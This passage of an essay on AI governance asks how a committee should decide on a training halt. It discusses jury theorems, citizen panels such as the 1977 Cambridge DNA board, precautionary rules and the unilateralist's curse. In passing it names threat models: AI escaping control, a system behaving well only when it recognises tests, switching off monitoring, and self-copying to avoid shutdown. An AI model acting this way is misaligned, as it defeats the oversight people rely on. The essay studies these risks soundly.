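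It is also unclear what doing nothing about AI would mean. Another reader of the 2024 essay pointed out that companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making a good product. For climate change, one can at least describe a world in which nobody tries to reduce emissions, but for AI there is no obvious baseline without safety measures to compare a policy with.

Restriction still differs somewhat from permission, because a developer whom the government stops is certain to lose something, while Ines loses only if the danger is real. It is therefore fair to expect supporters of the halt to make their case first. They should not have to produce evidence that nobody disputes, because a small group of dissenters could then block protection against almost any new danger. But if the committee accepts less, it has to decide how much evidence is enough, and its members will disagree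 about this partly because they disagree about P.

Englander's question suggests a fairer test, which is whether people on both sides could accept a policy if the other side's estimate were correct. Incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers would probably pass. The halt fails for Omar, who thinks it would sacrifice a lot for almost no benefit. Encouraging the open release of the most powerful models fails for Ines, because nobody could recall a dangerous model once others had copied it. Whatever the committee decides about the halt, it will impose a contested view on someone. Members owe an explanation to Ines if they vote to let training continue, or to Omar if they vote to stop it.

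## Do procedures judge catastrophic risks well?

The losing side will accept the committee's vote more easily if such votes tend to be correct. Ines could then take her defeat as some evidence that she has overestimated the danger. Whether a vote deserves this trust depends on how much the voters know and how independently they think.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known argument for trusting majorities is the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. It concerns a group that votes on a question with two possible answers, one of which is right. Each voter has the same chance, p, of choosing the right answer. The votes are independent, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely.

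If p is above one half, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If p is below one half, that chance approaches zero. With three voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

For 101 voters, the same method means adding up the chances of every result from 51 right votes to 101:

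P(majority is right) = Σ C(101, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, for k = 51 to 101

Here C(101, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of 101. When p is 0.6, about 61 voters are right on average, and the number is usually within about five of that. It is rarely 50 or fewer, so the majority is right about 98% of the time. When p is 0.45, about 45 voters are right on average, and the majority is right only about 16% of the time.

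| Each voter's chance of being right | 1 voter | 3 voters | 101 voters | 1,001 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 60% | 65% | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.45 | 45% | 43% | 16% | Under 0.1% |

A small difference in voters' competence therefore determines whether a large vote is very reliable or nearly always wrong. For the halt proposal, the vote might be on P, the claim that a system above the capability level would escape control. Nobody knows whether the average voter is more likely to be right than wrong about P.

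*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* points out that supporters of expert rule can also use the theorem, by applying it to a vote among experts only. Eleven independent experts who are each right 80% of the time would produce a correct majority about 99% of the time, slightly more often than the 101 voters at 60%. The theorem therefore supports adding voters as long as they are competent and independent, which is not in itself an argument for democracy.

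The theorem also applies only when there is a right answer, so it can't help if Ines and Omar disagree about goals rather than about P.

### Shared sources and shared mistakes

Real voters get much of their information from the same sources. If the 101 voters all follow one newspaper that is right 60% of the time, they will all vote the same way, and the majority will also be right 60% of the time. If they divide evenly among three such newspapers that reach their views independently, the readers of any two form a majority, and the majority is right 65% of the time. With five newspapers, the figure is 68%, the same as for a vote among the five editors.

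Voters who never read the same newspaper can still share a mistake if the evidence itself is misleading. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the public evidence about AI is a good guide, in which case each voter is right with probability 0.65. There is a 20% chance that it is misleading, and then each is right with probability 0.4. On average, each voter is still right 60% of the time:

0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.6

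But the majority of 101 voters is now right only about 80% of the time, because it is almost always right when the evidence is good and almost always wrong when the evidence is misleading. A million voters would do no better, because adding people cancels out their separate mistakes but not the mistake they share when the evidence misleads them.

That is a serious limit for AI, where everyone relies on much the same history. No AI system has caused a catastrophe so far, and if that is a poor guide to what more capable systems will do, nearly all voters could underestimate the risk at once. A frightening incident, such as the attack on Hugging Face, could lead them all to overestimate it. Experts who rely on the same evidence have the same problem.

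### A small field with a common outlook

Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that the people who study existential risk should not judge it alone. When they wrote the paper, both worked in the field, at research centres in Oxford and Cambridge. They say most of the field is clustered in those two cities and the San Francisco Bay Area, and that billionaires and millionaires provide much of its money. They also think its most influential work depends on an unusual set of values, which they call the "techno-utopian approach". On this view, the future could contain enormous numbers of happy, technologically enhanced beings, and failing to reach that future would itself be a catastrophe.

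Cremer and Kemp argue that these values affect which policies the field considers. Their example is the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, which treats AI as the largest source of existential risk over the next century. The book recommends research to make advanced AI safe, rather than delaying or stopping its development. People who don't want the high-tech future might have chosen to stop it.

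Cremer and Kemp want deliberative assemblies of ordinary citizens to approve the field's policy recommendations before they go ahead. Citizens will bear the risk whichever policy a government adopts, and Cremer and Kemp expect them to refuse extreme measures that a small group might talk itself into. They also expect the assemblies to judge more accurately, citing models by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which a diverse group of problem-solvers outperforms a less diverse group whose members are individually more accurate.

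The argument about values is strong because deciding which risks are worth taking isn't a technical question. It is a little dated, since part of the field now wants governments to be able to stop AI development, for example through MIRI's proposed off switch.

The argument about accuracy is weaker. Cremer and Kemp point to surveys that found little public support for using nuclear weapons and strong support for action on climate change, and note complaints that citizens are too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified organisms. This suggests that people care about catastrophes, but not that they can tell real dangers from imaginary ones. If citizens are cautious about every new technology, they will support the halt whether or not P is true, so the committee will learn nothing about P from their support.

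### Would the knowledgeable do better?

Some philosophers draw the opposite conclusion and favour epistocracy, a system that gives more political power to people who know more. Jason Brennan, who wrote *Against Democracy*, is one of the best known. The case against lay voters starts from the fact that a single vote almost never changes the result. Learning enough to vote well takes a lot of time, so it can be rational to stay ignorant. It can even be rational to hold badly supported beliefs, because someone who moderates their opinions may lose friends on their own side.

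Porter and Gibbons, in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, apply this evidence to catastrophes. Citing Brennan, they argue that most voters probably have no better than an even chance of being right on many important issues, including existential risk. If so, the jury theorem counts against democracy. They accept that diverse groups sometimes outperform experts, but only when the members are competent enough, and they doubt that electorates are. Elections are another problem, because politicians gain more from visible benefits now than from preventing a disaster that would happen after they leave office.

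Porter and Gibbons argue that nobody knows which political system would minimise existential risk, and they do not conclude that experts should rule. We can't wait for a catastrophe to see which governments handle it best, and comparing today's democracies with today's dictatorships tells us little about untried systems.

Porter and Gibbons use Rawls's "original position", a thought experiment in which people choose principles of justice for their society without knowing who they will be in it or which generation they will belong to. Rawls thought these people would insist on equal political rights for everyone. Porter and Gibbons reply that people in that position would also want to survive, so they would hesitate to rule out systems that might protect them better. Porter and Gibbons compare the choice to betting on several horse races after seeing only one of the horses, a colt with three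 legs in casts. The other horses may be in worse shape, but that is no reason to bet everything on the colt.

So they recommend "political experimentalism", which would let societies try some undemocratic systems as long as people kept their other basic liberties. They say this gives a significant reason against treating democracy as a requirement of justice, but not necessarily a decisive one, because they leave aside considerations such as self-respect.

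This caution is reasonable, but it doesn't give the committee a better procedure to use now. Experiments with whole political systems would take years and would test those systems on ordinary problems. Epistocracy is also weak here because a test of knowledge might exclude voters who know nothing about AI, but it would admit both the people who put the risk at 20% and those who put it at 0.12%. Whoever wrote the test could favour one camp by choosing which knowledge to reward.

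The evidence about ignorant voters also comes from people with little reason to study the question. A member of a small panel has one vote among perhaps a dozen and spends weeks listening to witnesses. Porter and Gibbons suspect that randomly selected bodies would do more to counteract ignorance than most democratic reforms, though they think a body that screened out the least informed might do better. They therefore disagree with Cremer and Kemp less than it first appears. Both sides could learn from a case in which a few residents, with time and good witnesses, had to judge a danger that divided scientists.

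### The Cambridge Experimentation Review Board

In 1976, Harvard wanted to build a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Some biologists feared that a modified microbe might escape and cause a new disease. Researchers had voluntarily put off some of the experiments in 1974 and met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 to work out safe conditions for them (Scheffler 2025, *Asilomar Goes Underground*). The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds US medical research, then issued guidelines with four levels of physical containment. Harvard's laboratory would be at the second-strictest level, P3.

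The dispute continued inside Harvard, where several biology professors opposed the laboratory. After a local newspaper reported the dispute, the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called public hearings. He asked whether the work would be safer in a maximum-security laboratory far from any city. In July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the more dangerous experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, and later extended it by three months. The council also asked for a board to review the danger.

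The city manager, James Sullivan, chose residents from different parts of the city to sit on the board. In a letter from the City of Cambridge (1976), he explained why he had rejected two other designs. He thought a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens would spend its time trying to win over the neutral members. He thought a board of scientists would be divided by the same dispute, because it would be very hard to find knowledgeable scientists who didn't already have a view.

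Nine people joined. They included a nurse, a structural engineer, a businessman and former mayor, a former councillor, a nun who worked for a hospital, and an infectious disease doctor. Another member, Sheldon Krimsky, was an academic at Tufts University who was sympathetic to Science for the People, a left-wing group that had criticised the research. The city's health commissioner was the first chair but gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest. That left eight voting members, half of them women. None was a research biologist, but they were not a random sample of the city.

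They had to decide only whether research at the P3 level might harm public health in Cambridge, and they could hire consultants and request reports from Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Cambridge Day describes them as working like a jury, meeting twice a week for four months and hearing arguments from both sides. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that they heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. The witnesses ranged from NIH officials to laboratory technicians.

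Scheffler reports that the board wanted proof of safety "beyond all reasonable doubt". The board can't have applied this standard literally, because it let the research go ahead while doubts remained and relied on extra safeguards to deal with them.

The board's recommendation was unanimous, and the council passed it into law by nine votes to none in February 1977. Even Vellucci voted in favour. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required laboratories to follow the NIH guidelines and added several conditions:

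- P3 experiments had to use strains of microbe that were unlikely to survive or spread outside the laboratory.
- Laboratories had to train their staff, try to detect modified organisms in workers' bodies, and report unusual illnesses.
- Each institution's safety committee had to include a technician and a community member with no ties to the institution.
- A new city committee would review every research proposal and inspect laboratories.
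- Each day of violation carried a $200 fine, and the city could close the laboratory.

The ordinance banned any experiment that needed stronger containment than this. *Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977) calls the conditions "significantly stricter" than the NIH's, while the Crimson's later account calls them only slightly more stringent. Most of the proposed research could continue, but people outside the laboratories now had some power to supervise it.

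The city called the board back in November 1980 to consider commercial manufacturing (McKibben, 1980, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*). In 1982 a technician at Biogen poured five gallons of modified bacteria down a sink. The company said the bacteria were harmless, but its president had to sample water from nearby sewers and answer questions from city officials. By 2024, 90 communities in the Boston area had passed their own rules, and the area had become the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies. Scheffler argues that many companies came to value local regulation because it made public opposition more predictable and investment less risky.

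### Truth, weak arguments and acceptance

People who favour citizens' panels often find the board an encouraging example. How encouraging it should be depends on whether a panel is meant to find the truth, expose weak arguments, or win acceptance for a decision.

It is hard to say whether the board judged the risks correctly. Scientists came to agree that the research was safe, which supports the decision to let it continue. But the laboratories worked under safeguards, so their record doesn't show whether the board was right to require them. The geneticist George Church, who took part in the early research, told the Crimson that the debate had concentrated on accidents and ignored deliberate misuse. The board's instructions would have encouraged that focus, since they concerned containment, monitoring and accidents.

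A unanimous verdict is also weaker evidence than it seems. If eight independent people are each right 60% of the time, whichever answer is true, their agreement favours that answer by about 26 to 1. But the board's members heard the same witnesses and spent 25 hours persuading one another, so their votes were far from independent. They also reached much the same conclusion as most molecular biologists, so a committee that followed the majority of specialists would have allowed the research too.

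There is better evidence that the board exposed weak arguments. In comments that Park and Thacher printed, Krimsky says that many claims of safety rested on analogies, assumptions or limited data, and that some members doubted whether results from tests under ideal conditions would hold in a working laboratory. The board also asked about organisms that might cause illness only years later, whereas the NIH guidelines had concentrated on short-term risks. Krimsky was praising his own board, but the ordinance's rules on health monitoring reflect these doubts.

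Still, Cambridge Day says that the scientists who favoured the research had both the data and the more polished argument. Goldman warned that novices can mistake fluency for knowledge, and this case doesn't show what the members would have done if the better speakers had been wrong.

The board did best at winning acceptance. The council had split 5–4 over the moratorium but was unanimous seven months later. George Wald, a Harvard biologist who had encouraged Vellucci to oppose the research, said in The Harvard Crimson that the board had done "a very important and highly successful job educating itself". Praise from someone on the losing side is good evidence that a procedure was fair, though some residents had still wanted a complete ban. The compromise probably helped too, because it gave supporters their research and critics inspections, whereas a vote on the halt proposal might leave one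 side with nothing.

Park and Thacher, who were critics of the research, thought such success would be hard to repeat. The board had depended on a city manager willing to appoint independent people and on local scientists willing to challenge Harvard in public. A panel on AI would need the same kinds of people. The 2023 collaboration suggests that informed witnesses would be available on both sides, but whoever chose the panel would strongly influence whether it used them well.

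### A court for scientific facts

In the same years, the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz was promoting a very different way to deal with divided experts, a "science court". A presidential advisory task force that he chaired published a plan for one in 1976. Scientists on each side of a dispute would present their case and cross-examine their opponents. Scientists from outside the dispute would then rule only on the facts, leaving elected politicians to decide what to do.

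Both designs let opponents question each other's evidence, but they relied on different people to judge it:

| | Cambridge board | Science court |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges | Residents with no stake in the research | Scientists from outside the dispute |
| What they decide | Whether the research may harm public health, and what rules it needs | Which disputed factual claims are correct |
| What happens next | The council votes on their recommendations | Politicians choose a policy, using the court's findings |

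The science court has an advantage for technical claims because its judges could follow an argument about the design of an experiment without first learning the basics, and they would be harder to impress with confident speaking. Keeping to the facts would also stop them from presenting a preference as a finding, which is the danger at issue in the argument from inductive risk.

But the separation would be hard to maintain. A science court asked whether Harvard's laboratory was safe would have needed to know how small a risk counts as safe, which is not a scientific question. The Cambridge board could avoid that question by asking which precautions would make the research acceptable. Members who disagreed about the exact risk could still agree to monitor workers' health.

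Sullivan's reason for avoiding a board of scientists also applies to the court. AI specialists already have opinions about P, and scientists from distant fields might have to rely on those specialists. However the judges ruled on P, the losing camp could explain why the judges had been misled, as Kappel expects the losers of a vote to do.

A science court would be more useful for a narrower question. Suppose a developer says its system passed a test for copying itself, and an outside researcher says the developer ran the test badly. Judges with technical training could examine the records and decide who was right, and both camps have reason to care about the answer. A citizens' panel could then use that finding when it considered which precautions to recommend, without having to settle a dispute its members can't follow. The judges would have no part in deciding how much risk is acceptable.

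### How to test a panel on AI

One board in one city is too little evidence to predict how well citizens would judge the risk of an AI catastrophe, and so is evidence that people change their minds after deliberating. Cremer and Kemp report that citizens who engage closely with a subject often become more concerned and more ready to act, and that climate assemblies have recommended sweeping policies. But greater concern is an improvement only if people were not concerned enough to begin with, which is the point in dispute about AI.

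A good test would choose participants by lot, because volunteers may already be unusually worried, as the audience at the Harvard event was. Each camp would pick its own witnesses. Participants would privately estimate the risk before and after the hearings. A similar group that did not attend would give estimates at the same times, to show how much opinion had shifted for other reasons.

The organisers would then have to measure the three achievements separately. They could check accuracy by scoring members' short-term forecasts about AI. To see whether members notice weak arguments, they could include a few with known flaws and explain the flaws afterwards. To measure acceptance, they could ask people in both camps before the verdict whether they would respect a decision against them, then ask the losing camp again afterwards.

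Running several panels at once would also help. If panels that heard the same witnesses reached opposite verdicts, the result would depend heavily on who was chosen for the panel, and one panel's disagreement would give Ines little reason to doubt her own estimate. If they all agreed, they might be right, or the same witnesses might have misled them all. Giving some panels different witnesses would help to show which, although no choice of witnesses could correct a mistake that both camps share.

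## What changes when the feared loss is irreversible?

After most mistakes, a government can review what went wrong and decide again. Cambridge could have closed a laboratory whose workers fell ill. If the committee wrongly rejects the halt and an AI system kills everyone, nobody will be left to decide again. Ines takes this as a reason to halt training now and study the danger afterwards. Omar answers that a halt also does permanent harm, because a patient who dies while research is on hold gains nothing when it resumes.

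Some losses are permanent whichever way the committee votes, so it can't decide on irreversibility alone. But the feared loss is sometimes so large that the dispute over its probability is irrelevant.

### When both estimates lead to the same vote

The agency's two scientists weighed a halt that would remove the whole risk. If a halt removes only a share r of the risk and costs c, it is worth imposing when

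p > c / (r × L)

As before, p is the probability of catastrophe without a halt and L is the loss if it happens. Suppose L is 1,000, r is 0.5, Ines puts p at 20%, and Omar puts it at 0.1%. These numbers are illustrative, though the two estimates of p are close to the medians in the 2023 collaboration.

| Cost of the halt | Worth it if the risk is above | Ines (20%) | Omar (0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
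| 0.1 | 0.02% | For | For |
| 1 | 0.2% | For | Against |
| 200 | 40% | Against | Against |

They vote differently on the halt only if it costs between 0.5 and 100, so the committee should roughly estimate that cost before it pays for more research on the risk.

Even inside the range, they could vote the same way without agreeing about p. At a cost of 1, Omar would change his vote if his estimate rose from 0.1% to just over 0.2%, which would still be only about a hundredth of Ines's.

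The value of L depends partly on how the committee weighs future losses, which economists usually discount by a fixed percentage a year. Gardiner (2004), a philosopher writing about climate change, repeats an example from Alex Dubgaard in which all the real estate in Denmark is worth $238 billion. At a discount rate of 5%, losing it in 500 years would count as losing $6 today. At the same rate, a loss of 1,000 in 2100 counts as about 27 now, and the risk needed to justify a halt costing 1 rises from 0.2% to about 7%. Gardiner also doubts that conventional economic analysis can handle damage that nobody can reverse or replace.

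### Combining the two estimates

If the cost falls in the disputed range, the committee could combine the estimates into one and apply the formula to the result. The simple average is again about 10%. The geometric mean of the odds is the square root of 0.25 × 0.001, or about 0.016, which corresponds to a probability of about 1.6%.

At a cost of 1, both figures are high enough to justify the halt. At a cost of 20, the risk has to be above 4% to justify it, so the committee would impose the halt using the simple average and reject it using the geometric mean. The two methods lead to opposite decisions at any cost between about 8 and 50. No fact about AI shows which method is right, so the committee's choice between them is a choice of procedure, and members who have done the arithmetic will know which side each method favours.

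Members could also manipulate either method by misstating their estimates. If Ines announced 60% instead of 20%, the simple average would rise to 30%. Omar could do little to lower the average, but he could lower the geometric mean almost at will. Announcing 0.001% would reduce it to about 0.16%, and announcing zero would reduce it to zero whatever Ines said.

A vote is harder to manipulate in this way. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) points out that a majority vote in effect uses the median estimate, so extreme figures have little influence. But when members fall into two distant camps, the median can jump. Suppose five members of a committee of nine put the risk at 20% and four put it at 0.1%. Replacing one of the five with a sceptic who shares the lower estimate would move the median from 20% to 0.1%, but the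 average only from about 11% to 9%. Whoever appoints the ninth member then has more influence on the decision than any witness.

### Precautionary rules

Some theorists favour a precautionary principle ("better safe than sorry") over relying on probabilities that nobody can justify. Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) quotes two well-known versions. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The Wingspread Declaration of 1998 goes further by calling for precautions even if science has not established cause and effect, and by placing the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity. It also requires an "open, informed and democratic" process that includes the people who may be affected, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of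 Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*.

Neither declaration gives a method for choosing between options. Decision theorists have two candidates that don't require probabilities. Maximin means choosing the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. Minimax regret means working out how much worse each option could turn out than the best alternative, then choosing the option with the smallest shortfall.

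The encyclopedia compares them using an example from Hansson, in which a lake seems to be dying. Adding a chemical might save it, or might be unnecessary or useless, and would harm the animals that drink there. A halt that costs 1 has the same structure:

| | AI is safe anyway | Only a halt prevents catastrophe | Catastrophe happens either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | −1 | −1 | −1,001 |
| No halt | 0 | −1,000 | −1,000 |

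The committee would reject the halt under maximin, because the worst possible outcome is a catastrophe that happens despite a halt, with the losses from the halt added. Under minimax regret it would impose the halt, because its maximum regret would be 1 with a halt and 999 without one. Each rule has defenders who consider it the precautionary one.

Another drawback of minimax regret is that it ignores probabilities, including the two camps' agreement that the risk is below 40%. If the halt cost 200, the largest regret would be 200 with a halt and 800 without one, so the committee would still impose the halt, although Ines and Omar both think it isn't worth that much.

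Gardiner proposes using maximin only when four conditions, adapted from Rawls, are met: nobody can estimate the likelihoods reliably, the people deciding care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, the other options could have unacceptable outcomes, and the dangers are realistic.

The halt clearly meets the third condition and arguably the first, since forecasters have no tested method for estimating this risk. Omar would dispute the second. Gardiner's 2004 article quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who calculated that a permanent loss of 2% of national income would delay the doubling of American incomes from 2060 to 2062, and thought nobody would notice. Ines could say something similar about a halt that delays new medicines by a few years, but people who die during the delay would certainly lose by it.

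The last condition is the hardest to apply. Hopster reports that writers on the precautionary principle all seem to agree that a threat must be a realistic possibility to justify precaution. Much of the disagreement between Ines and Omar is about whether loss of control is realistic. The halt must also guarantee an acceptable minimum outcome, which it can't do if it removes only half the risk.

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel objects that Gardiner's conditions describe an easy decision. If a precaution requires little sacrifice and is certain to prevent a disaster, almost any sensible rule will support it, so the case gives little guidance on harder ones.

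One could also treat catastrophe as worse than any amount of ordinary loss. In the formula, L then grows without limit and the threshold falls to zero. Ines and Omar would both accept any halt that removed some of the risk, whatever finite loss it caused. But Omar could use the same reasoning to demand faster AI development if AI had any chance of preventing a different catastrophe, such as an extreme pandemic. Stefánsson, in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, argues that models of this kind have serious problems. They may permit choice cycles, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, or lead to paralysis.

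### Can precaution forbid every option?

Sunstein thinks all strong versions of the precautionary principle lead to paralysis. Both regulation and inaction create risks, so someone who consistently avoids every risk cannot do anything. For example, one rule in the encyclopedia excludes any option that has any chance of an outcome below some fixed level. If the halt removes only half the risk of catastrophe, the committee would have to reject both the halt and the alternative.

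Sunstein thinks people still find the principle useful because they notice only some of the dangers. They mind losing what they have more than missing a gain of the same size, and they pay most attention to dangers that come easily to mind. After the attack on Hugging Face, it is much easier to picture an AI system breaking out of a test than a particular patient who would have lived if research had gone faster.

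Sunstein accepts that a government can act before it is certain, and that even a low risk can justify regulation. He compares such regulation to governments' heavy spending on preventing terrorist attacks. His objection therefore counts against the claim that precaution alone requires a halt, but not against a halt that its supporters defend by comparing the dangers of halting with those of continuing.

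Steel tries to save the precautionary principle by adding a consistency test. A government must first specify how much evidence of what kind of harm would justify which precaution. It can then use that standard to defend a precaution only if the same standard doesn't also count against it. On Steel's account, the principle could not justify a pre-emptive war such as the 2003 invasion of Iraq if no version of the principle could consistently recommend it. Among the precautions that pass the test, Steel would choose the cheapest.

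If the standard is that a government should ban anything that might lead to catastrophe, the halt fails it, because the halt might let a less careful country take the lead in AI. If the standard requires some scientific evidence, the committee has to compare the evidence for the two dangers, and the halt may pass. Compulsory testing could still be the better choice if it would make people equally safe at a lower cost.

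This answers the charge of paralysis but doesn't settle the disagreement, because Ines and Omar would now argue about which dangers have enough evidence behind them. That is still an improvement, because specialists can examine the evidence for a particular danger more easily than an overall figure of 20% or 0.1%.

### Who has to prove what?

The halt proposal, like the Wingspread Declaration, places the burden of proof on the developer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the proponent of an activity only has to meet a set standard, though critics sometimes think a developer must prove safety with certainty.

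At a halt cost of 1, a natural standard would be a risk below 0.2%. If a developer could run independent trials with the same chance of failure, it would need about 1,500 without a failure to be 95% confident of meeting that standard. Developers can run such trials for a specific behaviour, such as attempts to switch off monitoring during a test, but not for human extinction, and a system that recognises tests might behave well in all 1,500. A strict standard would therefore amount to a permanent ban unless the regulator accepted expert judgement in place of trials, in which case it would have to decide which experts to believe.

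Placing the whole burden on critics is no better, because the first conclusive evidence of a catastrophic danger could be the catastrophe itself. The encyclopedia describes a proposal from Arcuri to share the burden, under which those who want to regulate an activity would provide some evidence of serious or irreversible harm, and those who want to carry it out would supply certain information. A company that may carry on until someone proves danger has a reason to avoid investigating its own systems, and the proposal would encourage it to investigate. That is a good argument for putting at least part of the burden on developers, and Omar could accept it without believing that the danger is large.

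### Does delay keep options open?

Ines might rightly say that a halt keeps more options open, since a society can still build advanced AI after waiting but can't undo a catastrophe. That advantage matters only if people use the delay to reduce the danger. If nobody learns anything during a pause, it merely postpones the risk, and r in the formula would be close to zero. If a pause costs 1 and removes only half of one percent of the risk, even Ines should be indifferent to it.

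A pause might not settle the disagreement, since the forecasters in the 2023 collaboration expected even good evidence to leave most of it in place. A pause would probably be worth more if it were used for research on controlling AI systems, which could reduce the risk even if the two camps never agreed on its size.

Waiting can also close off options. Developers abroad may continue, and a country that pauses may lose influence over how they proceed. The committee should therefore give any pause a research programme and an expiry date, and ask its supporters what they expect to be different at the end.

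### Five developers and one mistake

If the committee leaves the decision to developers, they face a danger that would exist even if all of them were honest. Suppose five developers have each built a system with the same dangerous flaw, and each will release it only if it seems safe. Each has a 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least one goes ahead is

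1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67

If the five had to follow a majority vote, at least three would have to make the mistake, and the chance of that is only about 6%.

Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. It is closely related to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated the item's value. Many people in mid-nineteenth-century Australia could have introduced wild rabbits. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin did, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom and colleagues assume in their model that everyone acts for the common good, but AI developers also stand to make money from a release, which probably makes the problem worse.

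Developers can reduce the danger without a vote if each takes it into account when deciding what to do. A developer about to release a system that the others have held back should ask whether they noticed something it missed. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, someone who is the only person able to act should go ahead whenever the estimated benefit is above zero. If four people could act, each should wait until their estimate is one standard deviation of the error above zero. Few people can make such calculations, so Bostrom and colleagues also suggest deferring to a group or an institution about what to do while continuing to disagree with it. The microbiologists who paused their experiments before the Asilomar meeting did something like this.

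### Shared errors and the cautious minority

The advantage of a majority vote shrinks when developers make the same mistakes. They may use the same safety tests and hire from the same few laboratories. Suppose that one time in ten, a flawed test misleads all five at once, and that the rest of their errors are independent. Each developer is still wrong 20% of the time:

| How errors arise | At least one developer releases the system | A majority approves it |
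|---|---|---|
| Independently | 67% | 6% |
| One time in ten, all five share a mistake | 50% | 11% |
| All five always share the same mistake | 20% | 20% |

Shared errors make it less likely that a single optimist will go ahead alone, but more likely that the majority will be wrong. In the last row, the vote provides no protection.

A majority can also outvote the one developer who has found the flaw. If each of the five developers has only a 30% chance of noticing it, a majority would approve the system about 84% of the time. If any one developer could veto the release, the five would approve it only about 17% of the time. But a veto also makes it easier to block a safe system. If each developer has a 20% chance of wrongly thinking a safe system dangerous, at least one of them will block it 67% of the time.

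Which rule is better depends on how bad each error is. Suppose a needless block counts as a loss of 1 and releasing a flawed system as a loss of 1,000. If the chance of a flaw is 20%, the veto is far better. If it is 0.1%, the expected losses are almost equal, at about 0.84 with the veto and 0.89 with the majority vote, so even Omar has little reason to insist on a majority vote here. He would have more reason to if there were more false alarms or more developers, because the veto would then block safe systems more often.

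The developers also have to settle who votes. Bostrom and colleagues note that limiting the vote to those able to act may exclude people who saw the danger early and chose not to acquire the ability. A company that decided against building powerful AI, for example, would have no say. They also consider letting all those affected vote, which for a risk of extinction would mean everyone. National laws solve only part of the problem, because the country most optimistic about a technology is the most likely to allow it. The American bill could stop developers in the United States from acting alone, but not a foreign government.

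Bostrom and colleagues admit that history may not favour conformity. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues that the historical record is a reason to think better of unilateral action. Bostrom and colleagues caution that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been too deferential for other reasons.

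Ellsberg's case is a better guide to warning about a dangerous AI system than to releasing one, because a society can usually survive a mistaken leak. A rule that requires majority approval to release a system doesn't have to require it for an employee to report a danger.

### Measures both camps can accept

Omar and Ines can agree on some measures without settling their dispute over p, because those measures cost little for the amount of risk they remove. On the illustrative figures, Omar would pay up to 1 to remove the whole risk and Ines would pay up to 200, so both would support any measure that costs less than 0.01 for each percent of the risk it removes. They would also support a more expensive measure if it reduced ordinary harms, such as fraud or accidents, by enough to cover the extra cost.

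The policies that Narayanan and Kapoor recommended in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, such as incident reporting, are meant to be of this kind. Later that year, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) set out what the two of them and the *AI 2027* team could agree on, despite expecting different rates of change.

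The Asterisk article grew out of a workshop in July 2025. The participants looked for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Both sides wanted developers to disclose their safety measures and independent auditors to examine systems during and after training. They also wanted stronger protection for whistleblowers, legal protection for outside safety researchers, and more technical expertise in government. They agreed that current AI systems should not have autonomous control over nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions.

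Their remaining disagreements concern what would happen if AI became much more capable:

| Subject | What both sides accept | What they dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Nobody has solved it, and nobody should rely on it as the only defence | Whether other ways of controlling AI would still work once it far surpassed people |
| AI systems that automate AI research | Rapid progress in secret would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it | Whether automation would lead to superintelligence or run into limits outside the laboratory |
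| Test results | AI may soon match experts on most existing benchmarks | How much high scores reveal about ability in real work |

This is good evidence that people can support the same laws without agreeing about the future. But the authors didn't agree on a halt, and the measures they did agree on might not change Ines's vote for one. If audits and reporting removed a tenth of the risk, her estimate would fall from 20% to 18%, and at a cost of 1 she would still vote for the halt. The word "audit" also doesn't specify the auditor's powers. Both camps can accept an auditor who only publishes findings, but one who can forbid training until a developer proves its system safe would be enforcing the halt proposal.

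The committee might make more progress with a halt that starts only if auditors find, for example, that a system can copy itself and avoid shutdown without human help. The sceptics in the 2023 collaboration said that a real demonstration of such abilities would raise their estimates. If a demonstration would raise Omar's estimate above 0.2%, he would then want a halt costing 1 anyway, so he loses little by agreeing to it in advance. Ines gets a commitment that doesn't depend on whether a future legislature favours a halt. She may still fear that the finding will come too late, and the law would have to define it precisely enough to prevent disputes over whether a system had met the definition.

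### Is there time for a procedure?

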